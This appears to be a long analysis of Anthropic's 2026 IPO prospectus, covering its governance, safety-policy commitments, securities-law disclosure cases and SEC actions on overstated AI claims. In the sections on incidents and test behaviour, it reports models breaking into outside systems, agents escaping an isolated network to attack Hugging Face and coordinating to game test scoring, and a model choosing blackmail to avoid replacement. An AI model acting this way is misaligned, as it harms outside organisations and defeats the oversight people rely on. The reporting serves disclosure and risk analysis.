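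Anthropic's reason for putting its mission before profit is also new. Lemonade might give too much to charity and Coursera might charge too little for courses, but neither had to consider withholding its main product because it could kill people. Anthropic describes a conflict between profit and safety that may not resolve over time, unlike the conflict Google's founders described between this year's profit and later profit.

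Anthropic will also give 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). That stake would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the IPO. If Anthropic issues new shares for this gift, every other shareholder will own a smaller percentage of the company. Buyers can at least factor this dilution into the price they pay, because its size is fixed.

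### Whether the bargain is fair to buyers

Hiltzik objects that shareholders must have faith that seven people "will always do the right thing for humanity" and can do nothing if those people don't. He exaggerates slightly, because Class A votes would settle general shareholder matters if the founders deadlocked. But he is right that the warning gives buyers no way to hold anyone to the mission. The founders would have the same votes whether they sacrificed too much for safety or abandoned it for profit.

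He also asks what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and used their board majority against them. The rules give each side some power over the other and leave the outcome to the employees, so an investor can't predict it from a list of share classes.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" because it wants to sound like a normal company. If he is right, buyers may face larger sacrifices than they expect, and that kind of error could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic also tells investors that its culture makes safety and capability "mutually reinforcing", which is in tension with a warning that the two may conflict permanently.

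Yet Mowshowitz's reading also supports the suspicion that Anthropic will sacrifice very little. Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow its most advanced work. According to Mowshowitz, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if its competitors do too. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Trustees skilled at running large organisations might be reluctant to stop a release worth billions on the word of a few alarmed researchers.

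The case for the structure starts from consent, since someone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share knew that it came with a weak vote. The Legal 500 article advises founders to design their control before the IPO and disclose it on the prospectus cover, as Anthropic did, adding that "the price will reflect it, and that is the bargain." It contrasts Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after its IPO and ended up in court.

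A lower share price can only compensate buyers for something they can estimate, though. Suppose Anthropic gives up a fifth of a year's profit for its mission once every four years. That costs an average of 5% of profits, so its shares are worth about 5% less than those of an identical company that never does this. If it happens once every forty years, the cost is 0.5%. On an IPO of $81.3 billion, the difference between these two cases is about $3.7 billion. Anthropic has told buyers exactly who can make the sacrifice but almost nothing about how often it expects to make it. Many people will also hold the shares through index funds, which buy whatever is in the index.

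The structure protects the mission from a hostile bidder or a few large funds, who could otherwise buy enough votes to elect directors who would release everything. Anthropic warns that its voting rules may make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. That is bad for shareholders who would like to sell at a high price, but good for anyone who fears what the buyer would do.

The founders would lose money too. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options, based on share counts in Financial Express. Those shares are worth roughly $141 billion at the IPO price, or $20 billion per founder. If holding back a model cut the share price by 1%, each founder would lose about $200 million on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, so most of that loss would fall on the charities. A founder with $4 billion left after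 the pledge may find it easier to forgo profit than a pensioner would, but may also want the money for good causes.

### What would show that the mission has cost profit

Anthropic's clearest example of putting mission before profit is its dispute with the US military. Its usage policy bars customers from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the company says in the prospectus that keeping these limits has cost it revenue. After it took this position publicly in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Freedom Bunker reports that the Pentagon also suggested it might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic drop the limits. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that a federal court ruled in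 August that the label was unlawful retaliation.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will accept a loss on principle, at least under public attention. It is weaker evidence about the override that the prospectus warns buyers about, because the founders' special share did not exist in February and there is no public sign that the Trust forced the decision. The net cost is uncertain. The refusal may have attracted some customers and kept researchers who would otherwise have left. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

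Better evidence that a company put its mission before profit would be a dated decision, an estimate of the money lost, and a record that the directors would have chosen differently on commercial grounds alone. A late release would not be enough by itself, because a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product can also delay a release. Board minutes could settle the question, but companies seldom publish them unless a court orders it.

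Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. Anthropic could use that report to name a product it withheld and estimate the lost sales, but it could also fill the report with research grants and partnerships, from which investors would learn nothing about what it had given up.

Shareholder votes will leave a clearer public record, because a listed company must publish the count within four business days. In the example above, 40% of all votes supported release. Anyone who knew that Founder LLC had voted against release could divide 40 by 49.9 and find that about 80% of the Class A votes had supported it. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and has not yet held an annual meeting as a public company, so no such count exists.

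## Warning investors that safety policies may delay or halt products

Anthropic's willingness to give up profit for its mission matters in practice whenever its staff decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. They make that decision under the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety policy is a developer's published, voluntary set of rules on when a model's dangers require safeguards, delay or a halt. It exposes shareholders to two risks. Following it may keep a profitable product off the market, but if the rules are weak or the company applies them loosely, people may be hurt and the company may have to pay.

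A single release can expose a lab to both lost sales from a delay and harm from the model. Suppose a three-month delay for more testing would cost a lab $6 billion in sales, and an attack made possible by the model would cost it $300 billion. The delay is worth it to shareholders if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than two percentage points. Nobody at the lab can measure that reduction, so the lab may wait too long or not long enough. Item 105 requires a warning about each material risk. Mentioning only the lost sales would imply that the safeguards work, and mentioning only the harm would leave out the cost of preventing it.

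Anthropic warns investors that its judgements about releasing models may be wrong, and that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. In the September draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said this work competes for funds with computing power and salaries, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. It also said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Any long delay would interrupt that cadence. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety, but it had said that safety took about 6% of its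 AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

### When Anthropic has promised to wait

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 to deal with dangers that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause.

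The newest version Anthropic had published by the summer is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. Four kinds of ability call for stronger precautions:

- helping people with basic scientific training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being able to sabotage important work that people have entrusted to the model
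- automating research, above all research on AI itself

For the first, Anthropic promises to maintain its filters, its controls on who may bypass them, and its searches for ways around them. It counts the fourth as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. These judgements rely partly on tests. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic warned investors that models may notice when it is testing them.

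Reaching one of these thresholds does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic calls models that cross the research threshold "highly capable", and it promises to delay only those models, and only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
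| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it, with no promise to delay |
| Any other, such as a close race with a careless competitor | None, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Under the old promise, shareholders could have faced an open-ended halt while competitors went on selling. The rewrite reduced that risk but probably increased their risk from Anthropic releasing a model it would once have held back.

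Anthropic can also change the rules again. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so investors may get no advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A prospectus that relies on the policy should therefore warn anyone buying shares because of a particular rule that the rule may not last.

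### What the halts of 2026 cost

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and gave no end date. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into systems during tests.

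Pausing training costs a lab little at first, because customers keep using the existing models. The loss comes months later if the next model is late, and by then outsiders cannot tell whether safety or slow engineering caused the delay. A cancelled release is easier for outsiders to see. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, on 28 September for safety reasons. The missing model may explain part of OpenAI's revenue shortfall in November, but strong competition may also have contributed.

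The US government can also halt a product. Export restrictions led Anthropic to disable its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, dates the order to 12 June and says the models were still off later that month. It distinguishes this from a pause under a safety policy, which would stop work on the next model, take effect before release and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. The two belong in separate risk factors because a company can describe what its own policy requires and can amend that policy, but can't do either with a government order.

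Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz in thezvi. He called that slow by the company's standards and attributed it partly to unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and a safety rule about customers' data, which Anthropic discusses among its risk factors.

In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and replies from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help it detect cyberattacks. Many business customers expect a supplier to keep nothing. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company admitted the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. On 23 November, four days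 after its shares began trading, Anthropic began letting business customers store the data on their own cloud services, though they must still keep it for 30 days. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attack and alerts both the company and the customer, but Anthropic cannot read the data.

The dispute with the Pentagon arose from Anthropic's limits on military use, which are separate from the RSP, and had lasted eight months when Anthropic filed publicly. In August a court ruled that the "supply-chain risk" label was unlawful retaliation. Nolan reports that a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A prospectus that reported only the August ruling would have been a half-truth. Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says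 that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Refusing the military can therefore lose Anthropic sales to companies that have no objection to its limits.

### Why promises about safety are hard to draft

Suppose a lab writes in its prospectus that it never releases a model before outside experts have tested it. If it has already broken this rule once, the sentence is false and investors can sue under Section 11. If it first breaks the rule two years later, a Section 11 claim is unlikely to succeed, because the sentence was true when the prospectus took effect. But if the lab then repeats the sentence in its annual reports, it risks a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5.

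A lab can avoid this by describing its intentions instead. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code, which it had publicly promoted. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled against the shareholders because a code of ethics is a statement of aspirations, not a promise that everyone will comply. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its precautions, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". That wording would help in court, but shareholders cannot tell from it which goals Anthropic would keep if they became expensive.

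A true description can also become false when the policy changes. When Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June, its policy required it to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. From 8 July it had to share them with at least 200 employees instead. A draft describing the old rule would have needed correcting before the public filing in October. Lawyers can date the description, warn that the policy may change, and check the description again just before the sale.

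The problem is harder after the listing, because federal courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made. Investors may also remember promises that the company regards as superseded. In 2023 Anthropic said that it would define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had no public shareholders then, but a listed company that gave the same answer would have to show that it had told investors about the revision as clearly as about the promise.

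The change to the data rule shows how advance notice can help. Anthropic made the change five days after the prospectus took effect, but it had said in September that it would introduce the new system in the autumn. If it had kept the plan secret, investors could have complained that the warning they read was about to go out of date. A large lab cannot avoid these problems by not publishing a policy, because California requires it to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks.

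### Two specimen warnings

These two risk factors are for an invented lab, and all the figures are made up. The first is boilerplate:

> **Our commitment to safety may harm our business.** We may delay, limit or discontinue products for safety reasons, which could reduce our revenue. Our safety measures may also fail to prevent misuse or other harm, which could damage our reputation and expose us to liability.

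The second is specific:

> **Our safety policy delayed our main product this year and may not prevent serious harm.** In March we held back Model 4 for 11 weeks because it gave usable help with a dangerous biological task in 7 of 50 tests. We estimate the delay cost us $400 million in sales. We released the model after new filters reduced this to 1 of 50 tests. A determined person could still obtain such help, and an attack could cost us far more than our $250 million of insurance. Two of the five members of our safety committee opposed the release. Our policy does not require a delay if a competitor already sells a comparable model, and our board can change the policy without notice to shareholders.

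The first warning is so general that a toy manufacturer could use it, and no fact could show it to be false. Almost every sentence of the second could be checked against the lab's own records and found false if it were untrue. The second warning also ties both risks to one decision, so an investor can see what the company gave up and what danger remained.

Being specific has drawbacks. The numbers can look more reliable than they are, because one failure in 50 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of around 10%. Attackers learn that the filters sometimes fail. After an attack, the victims' lawyers would quote the sentence about the safety committee, so the company's own lawyers would probably delete it first. But specific disclosure would make it hard for investors to claim that the lab had hidden the danger. The last sentence has very little downside for the lab, because both facts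 are already in its published policy. Anthropic could write a similar sentence about the RSP without revealing anything new.

### Whether labs can slow down alone

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Dagens PS reports that, according to the company, the call applied to models that could fully automate AI research, rather than to existing models. The company expected developers to be able to train such models soon. Anthropic told investors that building safe AI is "a collective responsibility" and that the market will reward it.

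In the RSP, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company whose revenue depends on frequent releases. Anthropic's promise to pause has also become much more expensive to keep. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise, a tiny fraction of its value at the IPO.

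Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), he argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that dropping them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. That could defeat Anthropic's own plan, since an industry-wide slowdown depends on competitors believing each other's commitments.

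The events of 2026 weaken the claim that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI shelved a finished model without waiting for an industry agreement, and Anthropic paused some of its own work. But these sacrifices were limited. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and no leading lab has stopped development for a year while its competitors carried on.

Shareholders can't easily predict when Anthropic would stop, because its promises to delay depend on what it knows about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. The company concedes in the policy that it will often lack enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. Shareholders also bear a risk if Anthropic's campaign succeeds, because a government limit on the whole industry would restrict its sales along with everyone else's. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's call, Dagens PS reports. If the labs agreed to slow down without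 government approval, they could face antitrust claims.

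## Describing as possible what has already happened

Before Anthropic went public, its models had broken into other organisations' computers, and hackers had used its software for spying. A company that knows of such events but warns investors only that they "could" happen may mislead them. US appeals courts disagree about when such a warning is misleading.

### Google's undisclosed flaw

In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that for about three years had let outside app developers see profile details users had not made public. Facebook was then in trouble over a similar leak, and Google's legal and policy staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention to Google too. Google fixed the flaw but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which included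 a general warning about security failures, had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw in October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

Rhode Island sued Alphabet under Rule 10b-5 on behalf of a state pension fund (Justia, *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc*, 2021). A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived part of it in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It reasoned that a warning that describes risks only as unrealised can mislead if some of them "may already have come to fruition" (quoted by the Jim Hamilton blog, 2022). It also found it plausible that news of the flaw would have significantly altered the total mix of information (Cooley PubCo, 2021).

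Alphabet objected that it had already fixed the flaw. The court answered that fixing it did not undo the consequences for a business that depends on users' trust. Google had found no evidence that any developer misused the data, so the exposure alone was enough for the case to proceed. Because the court ruled before any trial, it had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in 2022, and the company settled for $350 million in 2024.

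### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users from the maker of a personality quiz. Facebook learned of this in 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its reputation and business. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted everything, and Facebook's shares fell about 18% in the following days.

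Facebook argued that the press had covered the episode in 2015 and that the episode had not yet harmed its business when it wrote the warning. According to Hall Approved, the Ninth Circuit followed *Alphabet* in 2023 and held that shareholders had adequately alleged that some of the risk statements were false. The majority thought a warning can mislead if it treats misuse that has already happened as hypothetical, even if the extent of the harm is still unknown. One judge dissented on this point because he did not read the warning as a claim that Facebook had had no serious breaches.

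The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and heard argument in November 2024. Two weeks later it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken it, and gave no reasons. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place and other circuits free to disagree. The SEC had already acted on the same theory in 2019, when Facebook paid it $100 million to settle charges that the company had presented the misuse of data as hypothetical when it knew the misuse had occurred.

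### Yum's chicken

The court in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015) reached the opposite result. Yum owns KFC, which has thousands of restaurants in China. Some batches of chicken from its Chinese suppliers had failed laboratory tests for drug residues in 2010 and 2011, and Yum had not told investors. After Chinese state television reported on drugs in chicken in December 2012, Yum's sales in China and its share price fell. Shareholders complained that Yum had described food-safety problems only as possibilities.

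The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, upheld the dismissal of the case. It reasoned that risk disclosures are "inherently prospective in nature" because they warn investors of harm that may come and do not describe the company's present condition, so a reasonable investor would be unlikely to infer from them that the company had no existing problems. The court did not publish the opinion as binding precedent, so it carries less weight even in those four states.

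According to the Jim Hamilton blog, Alphabet's appeal to the Supreme Court listed the Fourth and Sixth Circuits on its side and the First, Third, Ninth and District of Columbia Circuits against it. Alphabet wanted the Court to see a conflict worth resolving, and its opponent disputed its reading of the law. The courts differ over what a reader infers from "could". If a landlord tells a prospective tenant that the roof could leak, most people would assume that it isn't leaking now. The Sixth Circuit assumed that investors do not read risk factors that way.

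### Why the wording matters more in a prospectus

All three cases arose under Rule 10b-5, which, unlike Section 11, requires proof of intent or recklessness. If a lab wrote in its prospectus that its models could break into outside systems when one already had, the lab could be liable under Section 11 even if nobody had yet noticed the break-in in its logs.

Facebook's 2012 IPO led to a claim of this kind. Its prospectus warned that users' move to mobile phones might hurt revenue, although the company had already cut its internal forecasts for that reason. A judge let the claim proceed in 2013, and Facebook later settled for $35 million. Also in 2013, the First Circuit revived a Section 11 suit against AMAG, a drug company that had sold shares without disclosing 23 reports of serious reactions to its main product. The court relied partly on the rule that is now Item 105. An AI lab may therefore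 need to include its incident records in the risk factors, even if every sentence there is literally true without them.

Whether a warning is accurate also depends on when the company made its decision. Anthropic warned that its safety policy could delay products. cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* reports that, shortly after the listing, investors learned that the company had postponed a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. If Anthropic decided on the delay after 18 November, when its registration statement took effect, the warning was accurate for Section 11 purposes. If it decided earlier, a buyer could argue that the warning described a delay as possible when it had already been decided.

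*De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, the law firm MoFo's response to the *Alphabet* ruling, suggests adding a disclaimer that naming a risk does not imply that it has yet to happen. SpaceX opens its risk section with such a sentence. The disclaimer makes it harder to read "could" as meaning that a risk has not happened, but it applies to every risk in the section, so readers still cannot tell which ones have happened.

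### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. When it published the case two months later, it estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Some security researchers doubted that figure.

No attacker was behind the next cases. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to an Anadolu Agency report that month. The incidents dated back to April. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

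OpenAI's case was larger. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their isolated network and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

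### How Anthropic words these events

Before Anthropic published its filing, an analyst named Rolfes said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that investors should check it for material safety incidents. He regarded such incidents as an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems, and expected that risk to appear as lawsuits, security costs, slower releases or lost trust among business customers.

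Anthropic reports several such incidents. NDTV Profit says Anthropic describes the 2025 espionage campaign, with roughly 30 targets and a limited number of successful intrusions. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, Anthropic also discloses that four of its models hacked into outsiders' systems. One gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information.

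| Subject | What had happened by the filing | Anthropic's wording | Status in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Campaign in 2025 | Describes the campaign, with its date | Fact |
| Other cyberattacks using AI | Several | Bad actors "have already conducted" them | Fact |
| Claude models entering outsiders' systems | Four disclosed incidents | Says it happened and describes one case | Fact |
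| Help with biological weapons | Anthropic blocked suspicious accounts in September | Models "have demonstrated" the ability; bad actors could use it | Ability as fact, use as possibility |
| Resisting shutdown, blackmail | Seen in tests | Press accounts conflict | Unclear |
| Serious incident at another lab | Attack on Hugging Face | An incident "could trigger" public backlash and regulation | Possibility |

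None of the quoted passages mentions the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times says that Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomy can lead to, and these may include that attack. The attack was OpenAI's, but Anthropic warns that another developer's accident could damage the whole industry. By October such an accident had occurred, and industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. A plaintiff could argue that this risk had already begun to materialise. However, the attack had been in the news for three months, and Anthropic's lawyers would reply that every buyer knew of it.

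The sentence on weapons is more vulnerable. NDTV reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked several accounts that used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A warning that bad actors could seek such help, with no mention of those accounts, resembles Facebook's warning. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic caught these users and had announced it.

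Press reports probably differ partly because a long filing covers the same danger several times. CBS News says models could access third-party systems, while NDTV reports that they did. A court would read the prospectus as a whole, so a plain account of the four break-ins in one place should protect a general warning elsewhere.

### Behaviour seen only in tests

Anthropic's researchers have seen models try to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios. In one, Claude Opus 4 was told that engineers would replace it and given compromising information about one of them. The company reported in May 2025 that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic found models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other controlled tests.

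Whether the blackmail in Anthropic's tests counts as a risk that "has happened" depends on what the warning is about. If it is about a model blackmailing a real person, the risk had not materialised, but if it is about a model choosing blackmail when that would keep it running, Anthropic had seen that many times. The *Alphabet* case supports the second reading, because a software flaw counted there even though Google knew of no one who had exploited it. But a software flaw puts real users at risk from the day it appears, while a laboratory scenario can be so contrived that it predicts little about ordinary use. Models may behave differently when they notice a test, so a run without blackmail also proves little.

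NDTV interpreted the filing to mean that models had already engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail", whereas IBTimes UK interpreted it only as a warning about future systems. A plaintiff could use that disagreement to show that ordinary readers were confused. Anthropic could easily prevent this confusion by stating, if true, that its models have done this in tests and that it knows of no case outside them.

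### Is "could" enough?

Companies have a reasonable case for describing a risk as possible even after it has occurred. Item 105 asks about risks, which are future events. A lab may block thousands of attempts at misuse in a month, and a duty to report each one would make the few that matter hard to find. Lawyers would also have to decide, under threat of liability, which small failure counted as the start of a larger one. Many incidents cost little, and investors can read about the important ones in the news.

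Describing a past incident as merely possible leaves out information that changes the odds. A standard rule for estimating an unknown frequency adds one to the number of months with an incident, adds two to the total number of months, and divides the first by the second. After 12 months of running agents, a lab with no break-ins would estimate a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) of one in the next month, while a lab with break-ins in four of those months would estimate 5 in 14 (about 36%). Both could truthfully write that a break-in "could" occur, though the second lab's estimated risk is five times as high. The rule is crude because it ignores any repairs the lab has made, but readers can't apply it at all without knowing about the past break-ins.

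The objection is stronger for events that only the company knows about than for those already widely reported. A lab can satisfy both camps by separating an event from its consequences. For example, it can say that its models *have* broken into other companies' systems and that this *could* lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, uncertainty about the consequences does not excuse vagueness about the event. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, so their lawyers have good reason to draft for that court.

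### What OpenAI would have to write

OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it will have to revise any warning that its agents might act outside their limits. The safe version would state that in July 2026 about 700 of its agents attacked another company during a test. It would add that in September an agent got past its internet restrictions, and that the company paused training and shelved a finished model. OpenAI would not need to explain how the agents did it, because those details would help attackers more than investors.

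OpenAI should also say how it found out about the attack. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Saying that OpenAI "may not promptly detect" such behaviour would again describe as possible something that has already happened. The same applies to harm to users, over which OpenAI already faces at least 14 lawsuits. The cost of the attack and the lawsuits may still be unknown, and OpenAI could truthfully say so.

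### Suits since the listings

News searches up to early December 2026 found no securities suit or SEC inquiry over risk statements by SpaceX or Anthropic. The SEC usually investigates in private, so there could be an inquiry that hasn't been reported.

SpaceX's wording is easier to challenge because it leaves out Grok's posts praising Hitler. SpaceX would argue that those posts were already notorious. Shareholders would also have trouble suing together, because the company's listing terms prohibit investor class actions. Jarvis (2026), in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, reports that lawyers expect a challenge to those terms and think the terms could leave the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

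Anthropic's shares fell below the $83 offer price soon after the listing and touched just under $74, according to cash.ch. A loss of $9 a share on 980 million shares would come to about $8.8 billion, though buyers would still have needed to identify a false or missing statement to recover it under Section 11. The shares then rose to a record of roughly $122, so anyone who bought in the IPO and still holds them has no loss to recover, but someone who sold at $74 does.

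## Overstated AI claims and the SEC's enforcement cases

SpaceX and Anthropic could face claims that they understated a danger, but the SEC's AI cases have been against companies that overstated something, usually what their products could do. Lawyers use the term "AI washing", after "greenwashing", for false or exaggerated claims to investors about a company's use of AI or what that AI can do.

### From Delphia to GenesisAI

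The SEC brought its first two cases about overstated AI claims in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data to AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) announced that Delphia had no such AI. Both cases relied on the Investment Advisers Act, which protects an adviser's clients, and neither involved a company selling its own shares.

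The case of Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, is closer to a lab's situation. In five registration statements, Presto claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), workers in countries including the Philippines and India typed in every order taken by the first version of Presto's own technology and about 70% of those taken by a later version. Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023, one executive complained that the company was quoting its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

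| Defendant | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | AI trained on clients' data helped choose investments | It had no such AI | Advisers Act, including its Marketing Rule | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Same | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto, 2025 | Its AI eliminated human order-taking | People entered most or all orders | Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2); Exchange Act, Section 13(a) | Order to stop, no penalty |
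| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, 2025 | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases without people | Contract workers entered orders by hand | Section 17(a); Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Contested |
| GenesisAI and its founder, 2026 | Revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, and a customer waitlist | No reasonable basis for the forecast, no waitlist | Section 17(a)(2) | Founder pays $50,000 penalty and returns $50,000 plus interest |

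Under Section 17(a)(2) the SEC has to prove only negligence. It took Presto's poor finances into account when it settled without a fine.

Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). The government alleges that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when the true rate of automation was "effectively zero". He pleaded not guilty in a parallel criminal case. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) calls his the first AI-disclosure case to head towards trial. Those charged in the other cases settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so judges have said little about which AI claims break the law.

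The law firm also describes an earlier IPO case, in which the advertising company Kubient told buyers of its shares that its AI had caught about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, although it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

The SEC brought its first case of 2026 focused on AI claims in August, against GenesisAI, by the count in The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). The company, which planned a marketplace for AI models, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). In September the SEC sued the operators of Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, alleging that both were scams. According to the SEC, one advertised its AI trading signals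 as 98% accurate but never traded, and the other rented out trading bots that did not exist.

These cases are small compared with a frontier lab's share sale, and a lab faces a far greater risk from lawsuits by its own shareholders. According to The Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the SEC obtained $343 million in civil penalties across all its work in the year to September 2026, about 0.4% of what Anthropic's IPO raised.

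### Private suits over AI claims

Investors filed five AI-related class actions in 2020, seven in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which draws on Stanford Law School's database. Fortune (2026) reports that a significant majority of the suits over the past five years alleged that AI capabilities were overstated. Others concern undisclosed risks or algorithms that failed, and five of the suits filed in early 2026 involved data centres.

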